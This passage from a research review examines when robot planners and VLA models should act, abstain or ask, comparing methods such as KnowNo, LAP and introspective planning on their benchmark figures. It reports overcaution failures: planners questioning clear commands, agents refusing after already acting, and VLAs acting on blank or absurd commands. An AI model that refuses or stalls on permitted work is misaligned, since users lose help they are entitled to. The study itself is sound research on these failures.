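*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting a robot as not starting only if its arm stayed within 5 cm of its initial position and touched nothing. Six VLAs in a simulated kitchen started moving in every run, even when the command was blank. Two versions of GR00T N1.7 also received commands such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither version ever held still, and they completed a task nobody had asked for in 61% and 73% of runs, respectively.

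When given a different valid command in the same scene, the same two models followed it 92% and 96% of the time, so the wording affected which task they did but not whether they moved. Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, because every recording shows a robot carrying out a task and some developers delete the moments when the robot is still.

A VLA can also infer the task from the scene. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without commands, and it succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that received commands. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image was usually enough to identify the task. A model that has learned to rely on the image is unlikely to react when a command makes no sense.

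### Teaching a VLA to reject a command

Jang and colleagues tried to train GR00T to hold still when it should not act. They replaced 15% of the training commands with blanks, neutral sentences or random letters, and paired these with no movement. The retrained models no longer completed tasks on such inputs, though in two of the three models the arm often drifted. But when a command named an absent object, all three models still started to act every time and completed some task in 66–70% of runs. They had learned to recognize non-commands, which did not help when an ordinary command named a missing object.

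Training on infeasible commands is more promising. For *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) made about 14,000 defective commands, many by changing one detail of a valid one, such as "blue block" to "orange block". Their model produces one of two markers, and the robot moves only if the marker means "act". In the main test, each run began with a defective command followed by a chain of valid tasks. The new model's success rate on the last task was 14.5% higher than the other models'. However, the team left the defective commands out of the success rate, so this figure does not measure how often the model rejected them.

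Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) measured rejection directly in *Do What?*. Before it moves, their model, *IVA*, can respond that a command rests on a false premise and suggest an alternative. False premises here include absent objects and impossible actions. In 225 simulated runs on nine tasks, the model detected 100% of the plausible but false commands and 97.78% of absurd ones such as "open the top elephant". It completed 42.67% of the valid tasks, compared with 38.67% for a similar model without this training, so it can't have rejected many valid commands by mistake.

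These results show that a VLA can learn to decline. But the model was tested on the same nine tasks used in training, each with a small set of sensible commands. It may have learned which phrases belong to each task without checking whether the object named in the command is there. A harder test would use new rooms and remove an object that the training commands often mention.

### When a substitute is acceptable

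A planner can sometimes help by replacing a missing object. If the user asks for a "bucket" and the robot's list has a "pail", the planner should carry on without comment. Near-synonyms need more care. Chakraborty and colleagues treat "detergent" as another word for "soap", which works for laundry but not for washing hands.

Users also misdescribe objects that do exist. Suppose someone asks for the bowl to the left of the plate, and the only bowl is on the right. Most people would pick it up, perhaps mentioning the mistake. If a robot did this, Hou and colleagues would count it as continuing despite a conflict, so some of the behavior they record may be what a user would want. Similarly, if the user says the plate is in the kitchen but it is in the lounge, the correct answer in *VLN-NF* is "not found", although a user at home would probably rather have the plate.

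Whether a planner should substitute a different object depends on what the user is trying to achieve. One of the infeasible commands in *OntoPlan* asks for a kitchen chair because guests are coming. The kitchen had none, but a chair from another room would have done just as well. The system wrote a plan for only one infeasible command, in which a user who wanted to read before bed asked the robot to "turn on the book". It planned to turn on a lamp. *OntoPlan* counts this as an error, but it is a good guess, and a wrong guess would do the user little harm. Turning on the shower in place of a washing machine is much worse, because it wastes water and leaves the clothes dirty.

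A reasonable rule is for the robot to substitute silently only when the user would not notice or care about the difference. If the replacement serves the same purpose but differs in some way, the robot should announce it early enough for the user to object. If the purpose is unclear, or the action would be hard to undo, it should ask. Existing tests seldom give credit for announcing a substitution. In *HEAL*, for example, the only correct response to a missing object is to produce no plan, so a planner that suggested a good replacement would score no better than one that did something unrelated, such as turning on the shower.

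## Does telling a planner that it may ask solve the problem?

Planners abstain from acting on far more ambiguous or infeasible commands when the prompt allows it. In the largest experiment on robot commands, a new prompt raised abstention from under 20% to about 90%. But the experiment included no clear commands, so we can't tell whether the planners became better at spotting problems or just less likely to act on any command. A smaller model that answered questions about a scene mostly became less likely to answer, rather than better at spotting problems.

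### Examples of questions in the prompt

The simplest method is to show the planner an example of a robot asking a question. Inner Monologue, a planning method from 2022, gives a language model ongoing text feedback, such as whether the last step worked, which objects are in view and what a person has said. The model needs no extra training. If an example in the prompt shows a robot asking which drink the user wants and waiting for the reply, the model can likewise ask which mug the user wants and wait for an answer.

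Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, compared Inner Monologue with ProgPrompt, another early method, in which the model writes its plan as a program. They added an "ask" action to ProgPrompt so that both planners could ask the user questions. The planners controlled a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls on a table. In 100 trials there was a duplicate of the target object, in 100 the target was missing, in 100 the command used a vague word such as "something", and in 100 the command was clear.

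The planner had to label each question with the type of problem. If the label was right, the planner learned which object the user wanted, and if it was wrong, the trial ended in failure. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model.

| Problem | Inner Monologue asked | Inner Monologue finished the task | ProgPrompt asked | ProgPrompt finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
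| Duplicate target | 70% | 62% | 26% | 24% |
| Missing target | 81% | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Vague word | 95% | 93% | 79% | 77% |

ProgPrompt could ask a question in every trial, but it did so in only about a quarter of those with a duplicate. Both methods did best with vague words, which a planner can detect without checking what is on the table. When the target was missing, Inner Monologue usually asked something but finished fewer than half of the trials, probably in part because it often mislabeled the problem. Rana and colleagues ran both methods as comparisons for their own system, so they may have tuned them less carefully than the original developers would have.

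The clear commands have no separate score, but we can estimate one. Overall, Inner Monologue responded correctly in 76% of trials and ProgPrompt in 55%. If these figures average all 400 trials, Inner Monologue handled about 58 of the 100 clear commands correctly and ProgPrompt about 67. The failures on clear commands could have been unnecessary questions or misplaced blocks. Inner Monologue, which asked more often about problem commands, seems to have done worse on clear ones.

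### Asking the planner whether it is certain

A slightly more elaborate method adds a second prompt, which has the planner label its next step "certain" or "uncertain" after writing it. The robot carries out the step if it is labeled "certain" and asks the user about it otherwise. Researchers often use this method as a baseline when they test statistical methods, including on the AmbiK kitchen tasks.

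The method takes little computation, and a program can easily read a one-word answer. But the planner has to look for a problem in a step it has just written. If a user asks for "the mug" and the planner has written "pick up the ceramic mug", the step fits the command, so the planner will find the problem only if it checks the scene again for other mugs. A yes-or-no label also gives the designer no threshold to adjust if the robot asks too often or too rarely.

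### A policy that allows abstaining

Yeke and colleagues tried three longer prompts on 1,000 of the RoboAbstention commands. The first stated a policy that the robot may abstain, that abstaining is valid and expected, and that it should abstain in any of the listed situations. The second gave nine examples, one for each of the eight problem categories and one of a clear command (picking up the only blue sponge beside a sink). The third combined the policy with the examples.

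| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

These effects are large for a change of wording. Gemini Robotics ER acted on 818 of the 1,000 commands with the default prompt and on 64 with the combined prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini still acted on 114, and adding examples to the policy hardly helped it.

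The averages below give each of the eight categories equal weight, however many commands it contains.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, category average | GPT-5.4 Mini, category average |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 19% | 12% |
| Policy | 92% | 82% |
| Examples | 93% | 71% |
| Both | 95% | 83% |

Gemini's rates ranged from 0% to 61% across the categories with the default prompt and were mostly between 84% and 100% with the new prompts. With the combined prompt, Gemini reached 100% on physical impossibilities and on commands that depend on taste, and 99% on contradictions.

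GPT-5.4 Mini was less consistent. Its category rates started between 0% and 33%, and the policy raised most of them to between 50% and 97%. With the combined prompt, it reached 100% on commands that depend on taste. But its category average was 83%, lower than its 88.6% rate over all commands, which suggests that it remained weak in some of the smaller categories. Ambiguous referents are one of the smaller categories in the full benchmark.

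The prompts also gave the planner much more than permission to ask. The policy lists all eight of the benchmark's categories, including unclear pronouns and the inability to smell. The examples are also close to the test commands. One tells the robot to put a chair inside a mug, while the benchmark uses a keyboard and a cup. Another asks for "my favorite snack", while the benchmark has "my favorite drink". A developer writing a prompt for a real home won't have a list of the problems its users will cause.

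The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of permission from that of instruction. The prompt with examples also tells the robot that it may abstain, so its effect can't be attributed to the examples alone. Yeke and colleagues did not test a prompt that only gave permission, which would have been the most direct test of whether permission is enough.

### Several models debating a command

In the most complex of these methods, several models try to agree on whether a command is ambiguous. *Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) tested it with three small language models: Llama3-8B, Gemma2-9B and Mistral-7B. One model, the leader, reads the command and a description of the scene, then either declares the command clear or proposes one clarifying question. The two followers then agree or disagree and give their reasons. If either disagrees, the leader revises its proposal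 and the followers respond again, for up to five rounds.

The commands concerned a table with three red, three yellow and three green blocks, and a bowl of each color. Some were vague about number ("a few red blocks"), some were vague about position ("near the yellow bowl"), and some used an unusual word for an object or color ("cherry-colored"). The results table shows how often each model recognized the ambiguity when working alone and when acting as leader.

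| Model | Alone | Leading a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 80.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 13.3% | 40.0% |

Debate helped the two weaker models a lot. With vague positions, for instance, Mistral went from 10% alone to 75% as leader. But Gemma alone did better than any of the debates. Since Gemma was a follower whenever Mistral led, part of Mistral's improvement may come from Gemma's objections. A designer with these three models would do better to use Gemma and skip the debate, which took a long time, 22 to 28 seconds on average, before the robot could start moving.

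About a third of the debates Gemma led ended without agreement, compared with 1.7% of Mistral's (although a table in the same paper gives 18% and 10%). If Davila and colleagues counted debates without agreement as failures, this could account for most of Gemma's decline as leader. A robot could instead treat the disagreement as a reason to ask the user. The paper does not compare debate with a simple vote, which would have been faster and might have worked as well.

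Some of the test's commands are also questionable. If all the blocks on the table are red, yellow or green, most people would take "the cherry-colored block" to mean a red one. A model that picks up a red block has understood the command, but it fails the test because it didn't ask.

### Better judgment or more reluctance?

The RoboAbstention results show that the default prompt was partly responsible for the low objection rates. A model that objects to 90% of problem commands when the prompt is reworded was already able to object. With the default prompt, the models may have noticed some of the problems and planned around them instead of objecting.

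Yeke and colleagues report no results on clear commands with any of their prompts. The clear example about the sponge may have discouraged unnecessary questions, but nobody measured whether it did. Davila and colleagues wrote a clear version of each of their commands but ran only the ambiguous ones, so Gemma's 80% could also reflect a habit of asking even when a command is clear.

The uneven results for GPT-5.4 Mini show that it wasn't objecting to everything, but they don't show that it rarely questions clear commands. A planner could spot contradictions more easily than duplicate mugs and still question half of the clear commands it receives.

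A rough calculation shows how much over-asking the policy could cause before it stopped being worthwhile. Suppose ambiguous commands make up 10% of the commands in a home, and the policy raises the share that the robot questions from 18.2% to 90.8%. With Derner's penalties of 5 for acting on an ambiguous command and 1 for questioning a clear one, the policy saves

0.10 × 5 × (0.908 − 0.182) = 0.363 per command.

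Clear commands make up the other 90%, so the policy is worthwhile unless it makes the robot ask about an extra 40% of them (0.363 / 0.90). If only 2% of commands are ambiguous, the limit falls to about 7%. We can't tell from the experiment whether these planners exceed either limit.

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* provides the closest test that includes clear items. It pairs 1,636 questions that a robot should not answer with 1,636 that it can. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, two prompts about abstaining, one coarse and one fine-grained. The paper reports recall and precision, which can be used to calculate how often the model declined answerable questions.

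| Prompt | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 28.6% | 8.6% | 20 points |
| Coarse | 75.9% | 57.6% | 18 points |
| Fine-grained | 61.9% | 41.2% | 21 points |

With the coarse prompt, the model declined many more questions, both unanswerable and answerable, and the gap between the two rates barely changed. Its overall accuracy at deciding when to abstain stayed near 60%. The prompt would seem very successful if we looked only at the unanswerable questions, as RoboAbstention does with commands.

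A second system, which explores a building before it answers, reacted even more strongly. Its scores imply that, with the fine-grained prompt, it declined 183 of 184 unanswerable questions and all 184 answerable ones. These numbers support the paper's conclusion that prompts change a model's tendency to abstain without fundamentally improving its ability to judge when it should.

They may not carry over to the planners in RoboAbstention, which are newer and were responding to commands. In Derner's workplace tests, where the prompt offered "ask" as a reply, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 had penalties low enough that neither can have asked more than 43 needless questions in 181 commands. So it is quite possible that current models can make sensible use of permission to ask, at least when they don't have to interpret an image.

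### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs clear commands that closely resemble the problem commands. *AgentAbstain* tests software agents this way, using 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ by one controlled change to the request, the data or the available tools. The agent should act in one task and refuse or ask in the other, and it gets credit for a pair only if it handles both correctly.

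Always acting and always refusing both score 0% on this measure. An agent that ignores the task and abstains at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The 17 models averaged 80.6% on the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% on those they should not, but only 45.7% on pairs. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5% on pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 was close behind at 59.4%. Gemini was better at acting (90.5% against 76.5%) and Claude at abstaining (79.0% against 65.4%), so a test with only problem tasks would have put Claude well ahead.

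*AgentAbstain* checks both what the agent did and what it wrote. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstaining, the agent's final reply amounted to a refusal even though it had already taken the action or delivered what the user asked for. A robot test that scores only the planner's reply could miss this error.

For a household robot, a pair might be the command "bring me the mug" given once with two different mugs on the counter and once with only one. RoboAbstention would be fairly easy to extend with such pairs, because it already lists the visible objects in each image. A program could put the name of an object that appears only once into the template that now names a missing or duplicated one. The prompt should then leave out some of the problem categories in the test, to show whether the planner can recognize kinds of problems it hasn't been told about.

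## Can a planner's own confidence show when it should ask?

A planner's confidence gives some indication of when it should ask, but not a reliable one. If two mugs score almost equally, the command may be ambiguous, but SayCan does not take this into account. KnowNo, a method from 2023, has the robot ask whenever more than one option's probability is above a threshold. A statistical procedure sets the threshold so that the robot succeeds about as often as the designer wants.

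KnowNo usually comes close to its target success rate. But in one test with GPT-4, it asked for help on 36.5% of clear commands and didn't ask on 14.5% of ambiguous ones. Most later methods try to improve the planner's probabilities.

### How KnowNo decides

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo around multiple-choice questions because the probabilities of whole sentences are hard to compare. A long sentence usually has a lower probability than a short one, and a model may split its probability between two wordings of the same action. Having the model answer with a single letter avoids both problems.

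For each decision, KnowNo goes through four steps:

1. The language model reads the command, a description of the scene and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different next steps, labeled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses the best option, and the program records the probability of each letter.
3. The program drops every option whose probability is below a cutoff.
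4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose from the remaining options. The user stops the robot if the right option isn't among them.

The cutoff comes from conformal prediction. The designer collects N example scenarios and marks the option that the user wanted in each. The nonconformity score of example i is

sᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the scene, the command and the list of options, and yᵢ is the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right option a low probability. The designer then chooses an acceptable error rate ε, sorts the scores from low to high, and takes the quantile

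q = the k-th smallest score, where k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

For a new scenario x, the prediction set is

C(x) = all options y with p(y | x) ≥ 1 − q.

### A worked example

Suppose a designer has nine examples with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80, and accepts an error rate of 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.60. Options with a probability of 0.40 or more stay in the prediction set.

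A user says "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot keeps each option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.40. If the plastic bowl gets 0.48 and the metal bowl gets 0.44, the robot keeps both and asks which one the user means. If they get 0.85 and 0.10, it keeps only the plastic bowl and acts. It would also act on those probabilities if the choice were between two harmless mugs and the command really was ambiguous, because the decision depends only on the probabilities. If no option reaches 0.40, the robot keeps none and also asks the user for help.

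The 80% success rate follows from how the scores rank. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the right option passes the cutoff. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A model that is often confidently wrong gets a lower cutoff, so the robot asks more questions.

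A stricter target has the same effect. With an error rate of 10%, q becomes the ninth score, 0.80, and the cutoff falls to 0.20. The robot now asks when the split is 0.70 to 0.22, where before it would have acted. An error rate of 5% would require a tenth score, but there are only nine. The designer would need at least 19 examples to set that target.

With only nine examples, the robot's success rate also depends heavily on which examples the designer happens to collect. The 80% is an average over all possible sets of nine, and about one set in 20 would produce a robot that succeeds less than 57% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and made the cutoff stricter, so that 99% of sets that size would meet the target. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for an average of about 89%. Labeling 400 one-step examples took them about an hour and a half. A manufacturer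 could easily spend that long, but a family might not want to.

### Plans with several steps

A robot that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a three-step plan only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) if its errors are independent. The steps are also connected, since each action changes the scene that the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues deal with both problems by treating the whole plan as one example. Its score depends on the step at which the model gave the right action the lowest probability:

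s = 1 − min [ p(y¹ | x¹), p(y² | x²), …, p(yᵀ | xᵀ) ],

where T is the number of steps. If the right actions had probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.70, the score of the plan is 0.50. The designer finds q from these scores as before, and the robot applies the cutoff 1 − q at every step.

This works because if the least probable of the right actions passes the cutoff, the others do too. The chance that the right action stays available throughout the plan is therefore at least 1 − ε. But a longer plan is more likely to include a step where the model gives the right action a low probability, so the cutoff tends to be lower and the robot asks more often.

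Some steps have several acceptable answers. If a user asks for a soda and would accept either a Coke or a Sprite, KnowNo calibrates on the one the model gives the higher probability. The guarantee is then only that the prediction set contains at least one acceptable option.

### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo's guarantee is about average success, and it assumes that new scenarios come from the same source as the examples, the user answers correctly, the scene description is accurate, and the robot can carry out the action it selects. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first assumption is less plausible when decisions come in sequence. It would also be harder to meet in a home, where people buy new things, have guests and change how they talk to the robot.

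The guarantee doesn't mean that the robot will recognize any particular ambiguous command. Suppose a designer calibrates on 100 commands, 80 clear and 20 ambiguous between two mugs. On the clear commands, the model gives the right option a confidence of 0.95. On the ambiguous ones, it gives one mug 0.85 and the other 0.10, and the user wants the favored mug half the time. For a target success rate of 85%, the cutoff is 0.85. Exactly one option meets the cutoff every time, so the robot never asks, and it still succeeds on 90 of the 100 commands.

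A single cutoff also treats all errors alike. Under Derner's penalties, a robot should be more certain that a command is clear when a mistake could be unsafe than when it could only mean bringing the wrong mug. KnowNo uses one success target for both. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that, for agents in general, two situations with the same risk of failure can call for different responses because the agent can recover from one error but not the other.

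KnowNo also does not minimize the number of questions. If the model's probabilities are accurate, conformal prediction gives the smallest prediction sets on average. But a set of two options and a set of four both lead to one question, so smaller sets do not always mean fewer questions. Ren and colleagues left minimizing questions to future work.

### What KnowNo achieved in 2023

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo with PaLM 2, a Google model, on a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls. The commands used odd names for objects ("receptacle" for a bowl), vague numbers ("a few blocks") or vague positions ("next to the green bowl"). Overall, KnowNo came closer to the 85% target than the five alternatives did.

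The most informative comparison is between KnowNo and what Ren and colleagues call Simple Set, which uses the same letter probabilities without calibration. Simple Set adds options, from most to least probable, until their total probability passes the target. KnowNo needed less help to reach the same success rate, up to 24% less in the most ambiguous setting. Asking the model whether it was certain, a much simpler method, also did well at some success rates.

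Another alternative was to run the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and count how often it chose each letter. This worked well for looser targets, but it took 20 times as much computation, and sometimes none of the 20 runs chose the right option. Park and colleagues' CLARA also relies on repeated sampling.

The team then used real robots. One arm sorted toy food over several steps, according to a person's partly stated preferences. A mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, moved or threw away objects in a single step. In the table, "No questions" means the robot always took the most probable option.

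| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No questions | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | No questions | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans (75% for sorting and 85% for the kitchen), and questions clearly helped, but the robot needed a lot of them. In the sorting test, it asked at least one question in 92% of trials. In the kitchen, it asked in 67% of trials, and questions raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points, so in roughly 42 of every 100 trials, asking made no difference to whether the plan was correct. Some of these questions were still reasonable, because a robot that guesses between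 two drinks will sometimes be right. The kitchen robot's task completion rate was also 11 percentage points lower than its rate of correct plans, and KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover failures of execution.

KnowNo needed more human help to meet its guarantee when it used a weaker language model. GPT-3.5 tended to favor options D and E whatever they contained. With this model, KnowNo still planned correctly in 87% of kitchen trials, but it asked for help in 86% of them. A designer who looked only at the success rate would not notice how much more often the planner bothered its user.

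### Removing options that make no sense

Some unnecessary questions arise because the model gives a high probability to an option that the robot should never consider, such as picking up an object that isn't there. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, multiply each option's probability by a feasibility score between 0 and 1:

new score = probability of the letter × feasibility.

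The researchers tried three ways to compute feasibility. The simplest gives an option a score of 1 if every object it mentions is on the list of objects in the scene, and 0 otherwise. The second runs an image-recognition model on the camera picture and averages its confidence that each object is present. The third asks the language model whether the action is possible and safe in this scene, and uses the probability of the answer "True".

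In the bowl example, the language model might rate the plastic bowl at 0.95 for feasibility and the metal one at 0.05. The scores change from 0.48 and 0.44 to about 0.46 and 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.40, the robot would now heat the plastic bowl without asking, which is what most users would want. (In practice, the designer would have to recalibrate the cutoff for the new scores.)

Mullen and Manocha tested LAP on KnowNo's tasks with GPT-4. They tried a wide range of cutoffs instead of calibrating one, and compared how much help each method needed for the same success rate. In simulation, at a 60% success rate, the share of trials with a question fell from 30.1% with KnowNo to 8.9% with LAP and the object list. In the kitchen test on a real wheeled robot, at a 70% success rate, it fell from 63% to 42% with the object list and the safety question combined. The robot had no arm, so a person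 put the objects in its basket.

These reductions are large, but a robot that fails 30% or 40% of the time would not be much use at home. LAP's advantage over KnowNo was smaller when averaged over all the cutoffs. The area under the curve of success against help (higher is better) was 0.780 for LAP and 0.699 for KnowNo in simulation, and 0.72 and 0.67 in the kitchen.

The comparison also depends on the prompt. According to Mullen and Manocha, the KnowNo team used different examples for each type of ambiguity in the simulated tasks, matched to the commands. Mullen and Manocha used one prompt for all types, reasoning that a robot can't know in advance what kind of ambiguity it will face. Using one prompt makes their test more realistic, but it may also explain part of any difference from KnowNo's original results.

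LAP helps little with the most ordinary kind of ambiguity, where several options are all feasible. If a ceramic mug and a glass mug are both on the counter and safe to carry, both have a feasibility of about 1, so their scores stay the same. If the model was overconfident about the ceramic mug, it remains so. LAP mainly helps by removing bad options, which reduces pointless questions and prevents some bad actions. *AmbiK* (2025) later tested both KnowNo and LAP on everyday kitchen tasks.

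The object list also has to be accurate. Mullen and Manocha had a vision-language model write the list for 20 scenes, and in four of them the model listed objects that weren't there. The image-recognition score helped catch these errors, but it did worse than the list when the list was accurate.

### Reasoning from stored examples

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, give the planner worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity. Before deployment, they show a language model about 400 tasks with the options a person marked as valid, and the model explains in writing why those options are valid. When a new command arrives, the system finds the three most similar stored commands and adds their explanations to the prompt. The planner then reasons about the new command in the same way.

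After this reasoning, the planner can choose its options in two ways. In the direct version, the model writes down which options are valid, and if there are several, the robot asks for clarification. In the conformal version, the program reads the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters and applies a calibrated cutoff, as in KnowNo.

Liang and colleagues also argued that success and help rates hide important errors. For example, a robot that asks "Coke, Sprite or apple?" when the user wanted a soda counts as successful, even though an apple isn't a soda. They therefore measured over-asking, overstepping (the share of the planner's confident decisions that are wrong) and the exact-set rate (how often the planner's options are exactly the valid ones).

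The table shows results with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen commands, many of which involve safety. The conformal methods had a success target of 85%.

| Method | Success | Over-asking | Overstepping | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

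KnowNo almost exactly met its target success rate, yet it was uncertain about half of the clear commands and wrong in over a third of its confident decisions. So a planner can meet its target for average success and still be bad at telling when to ask.

The stored explanations reduced both errors. Surprisingly, the direct version did much better than the conformal one, even though the model had done the same kind of reasoning in both. Part of the gap comes from the conformal version's 85% success target. A method calibrated to that target drops options until it fails about 15% of the time, so it can't match a planner that succeeds 96.5% of the time without calibration. A higher target would have raised the conformal version's success rate, but the planner would also have asked more questions.

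The letters may also express ambiguity poorly. The conformal version has the model name the single most correct option, as if only one could be right, while the direct version lets it list several. Liang and colleagues tried calibrating over whole sets of options instead, but this made the planner even more cautious.

The most direct evidence comes from a separate test that measured how often each method would have asked when given 200 clear and 200 ambiguous commands.

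| Model | Method | Asked about clear commands | Asked about ambiguous commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | KnowNo | 67.0% | 86.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Step-by-step reasoning | 32.5% | 92.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Introspective planning, direct | 14.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | KnowNo | 36.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | Step-by-step reasoning | 16.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Introspective planning, direct | 1.0% | 90.5% |

With both models, KnowNo asked about ambiguous commands more often than about clear ones, so its probabilities contain some information about ambiguity. But the model's written answer was better in both respects, even without stored explanations. In a home where one command in ten is ambiguous, only about 21% of KnowNo's questions with GPT-4 would concern an ambiguous command, compared with 91% for direct introspective planning.

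This comparison is a little unfair to KnowNo because its cutoff was set using a mixture of commands rather than sets that were all clear or all ambiguous. It may also overstate how well introspective planning works, because the stored tasks and the test commands have similar objects and phrasing. Still, on 100 commands with new objects and instructions, the direct version of introspective planning found the exact set of valid options 84% of the time, compared with 37% for KnowNo. Liang and colleagues found that about 100 stored tasks were enough for good results on the ordinary kitchen commands.

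The direct version has no guarantee and no cutoff that a designer can adjust if users complain about its questions. A designer has to choose between a planner that seems to judge better and one whose average success is easier to control.

### Training a model to leave fewer options

The methods so far leave the language model unchanged. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, argue that planners ask so many questions partly because the model wasn't trained with prediction sets in mind. They fine-tune it with an extra penalty that applies when the prediction set contains a wrong action as well as the right one. If the cutoff is 0.40 and the strongest wrong action has a probability of 0.45, the penalty is roughly the difference, 0.05. They recalculate the cutoff at regular intervals during training because the model's probabilities keep changing.

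In tests on simulated grid-world planning tasks, this fine-tuning method led to smaller sets of options and fewer requests for help than other fine-tuning methods. It should help when the model is uncertain about a command that has one right answer. But when a command is truly ambiguous, penalizing the model for keeping a second option could teach it to express too much confidence in one reading, so the training data would need to mark all the reasonable readings as correct.

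Fine-tuning can also fail to carry over to new kinds of commands. When Mullen and Manocha fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write the options for LAP, the robot needed help 14% more often on average, mainly because the model did badly on types of ambiguity that weren't in its training data.

### Considering what the user might want

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) introduces uncertainty-aware policy steering, which is meant to reduce overconfidence by having the model list what the user might mean before it judges the options. The method also takes into account what the robot can do, whereas KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out the option it chooses.

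The robot's control program first proposes ten possible movements. A learned simulator predicts what the camera would show after each of them, and a Gemini model describes each outcome in words, such as "the robot puts the block in the right hole". These descriptions become the multiple-choice options, together with "none of the above". After calibration, the robot responds in one of three ways:

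- If only one movement remains, it carries out that movement.
- If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm, and learns from the correction.

Suppose the user says "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side", and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. A model that compares the options directly may give nearly all the probability to the right-hand hole, because it is the only hole mentioned. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list possible intentions θ, estimate how likely each is, and judge the options separately for each intention:

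P(option | command) = sum over θ of P(option | θ) × P(θ | command).

If the model assigns a 70% probability to the user being right-handed, the right-hand hole gets 0.70. The other 0.30 goes to "none of the above", since none of the movements would suit a left-handed user. With a cutoff of 0.25, both options remain, so the robot asks. The calculation is useful because it accounts for an interpretation that the list of options left out.

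Yuan and colleagues also changed the calibration score. When a command has several acceptable options, KnowNo scores the most probable one, but they score the least probable one. The prediction set should then contain every acceptable option, so the robot offers the user a choice among them. In their calibration data, nearly all the ambiguous commands had scores between 0.5 and 0.7, so the model gave both acceptable options a probability of at least 0.3.

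The team compared their method with Forewarn, a similar system that has no calibration and asks no questions, on a real robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins. Each system received 20 straightforward and 20 ambiguous commands.

| Method | Success, straightforward | Success, ambiguous | Wrong action, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| New method, with questions | 85% | 65% | 10% |
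| New method, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 20% |

When the planner could ask questions, wrong actions on ambiguous commands fell from 8 in 20 to 2 in 20. Successes rose less, from 10 to 13, partly because the control program sometimes proposed no suitable movement. With so few trials, chance could explain some of the differences, including the apparent rise in wrong actions after learning.

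A few of the labels are also doubtful. One command labeled ambiguous is to move the cup into "any bin", but that wording makes it fairly clear that the robot needn't ask which bin.

Other ways of getting probabilities from the model did worse. When Yuan and colleagues had it reason step by step before scoring the options, it overestimated ambiguity and often asked about nearly every command. Liang and colleagues found instead that step-by-step reasoning reduced unnecessary questions, so its effect seems to depend on the prompt and on how the program uses the answer.

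The study also compared the probabilities of the option letters with numbers the model wrote when asked how likely each option was. The written numbers worked better. The letter probabilities often favored one option so strongly that the other valid one dropped out, and in simulation no method based on them struck a good balance between coverage and the number of questions asked. This is one study with an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it counts against KnowNo's assumption that letter probabilities are a good measure of doubt.

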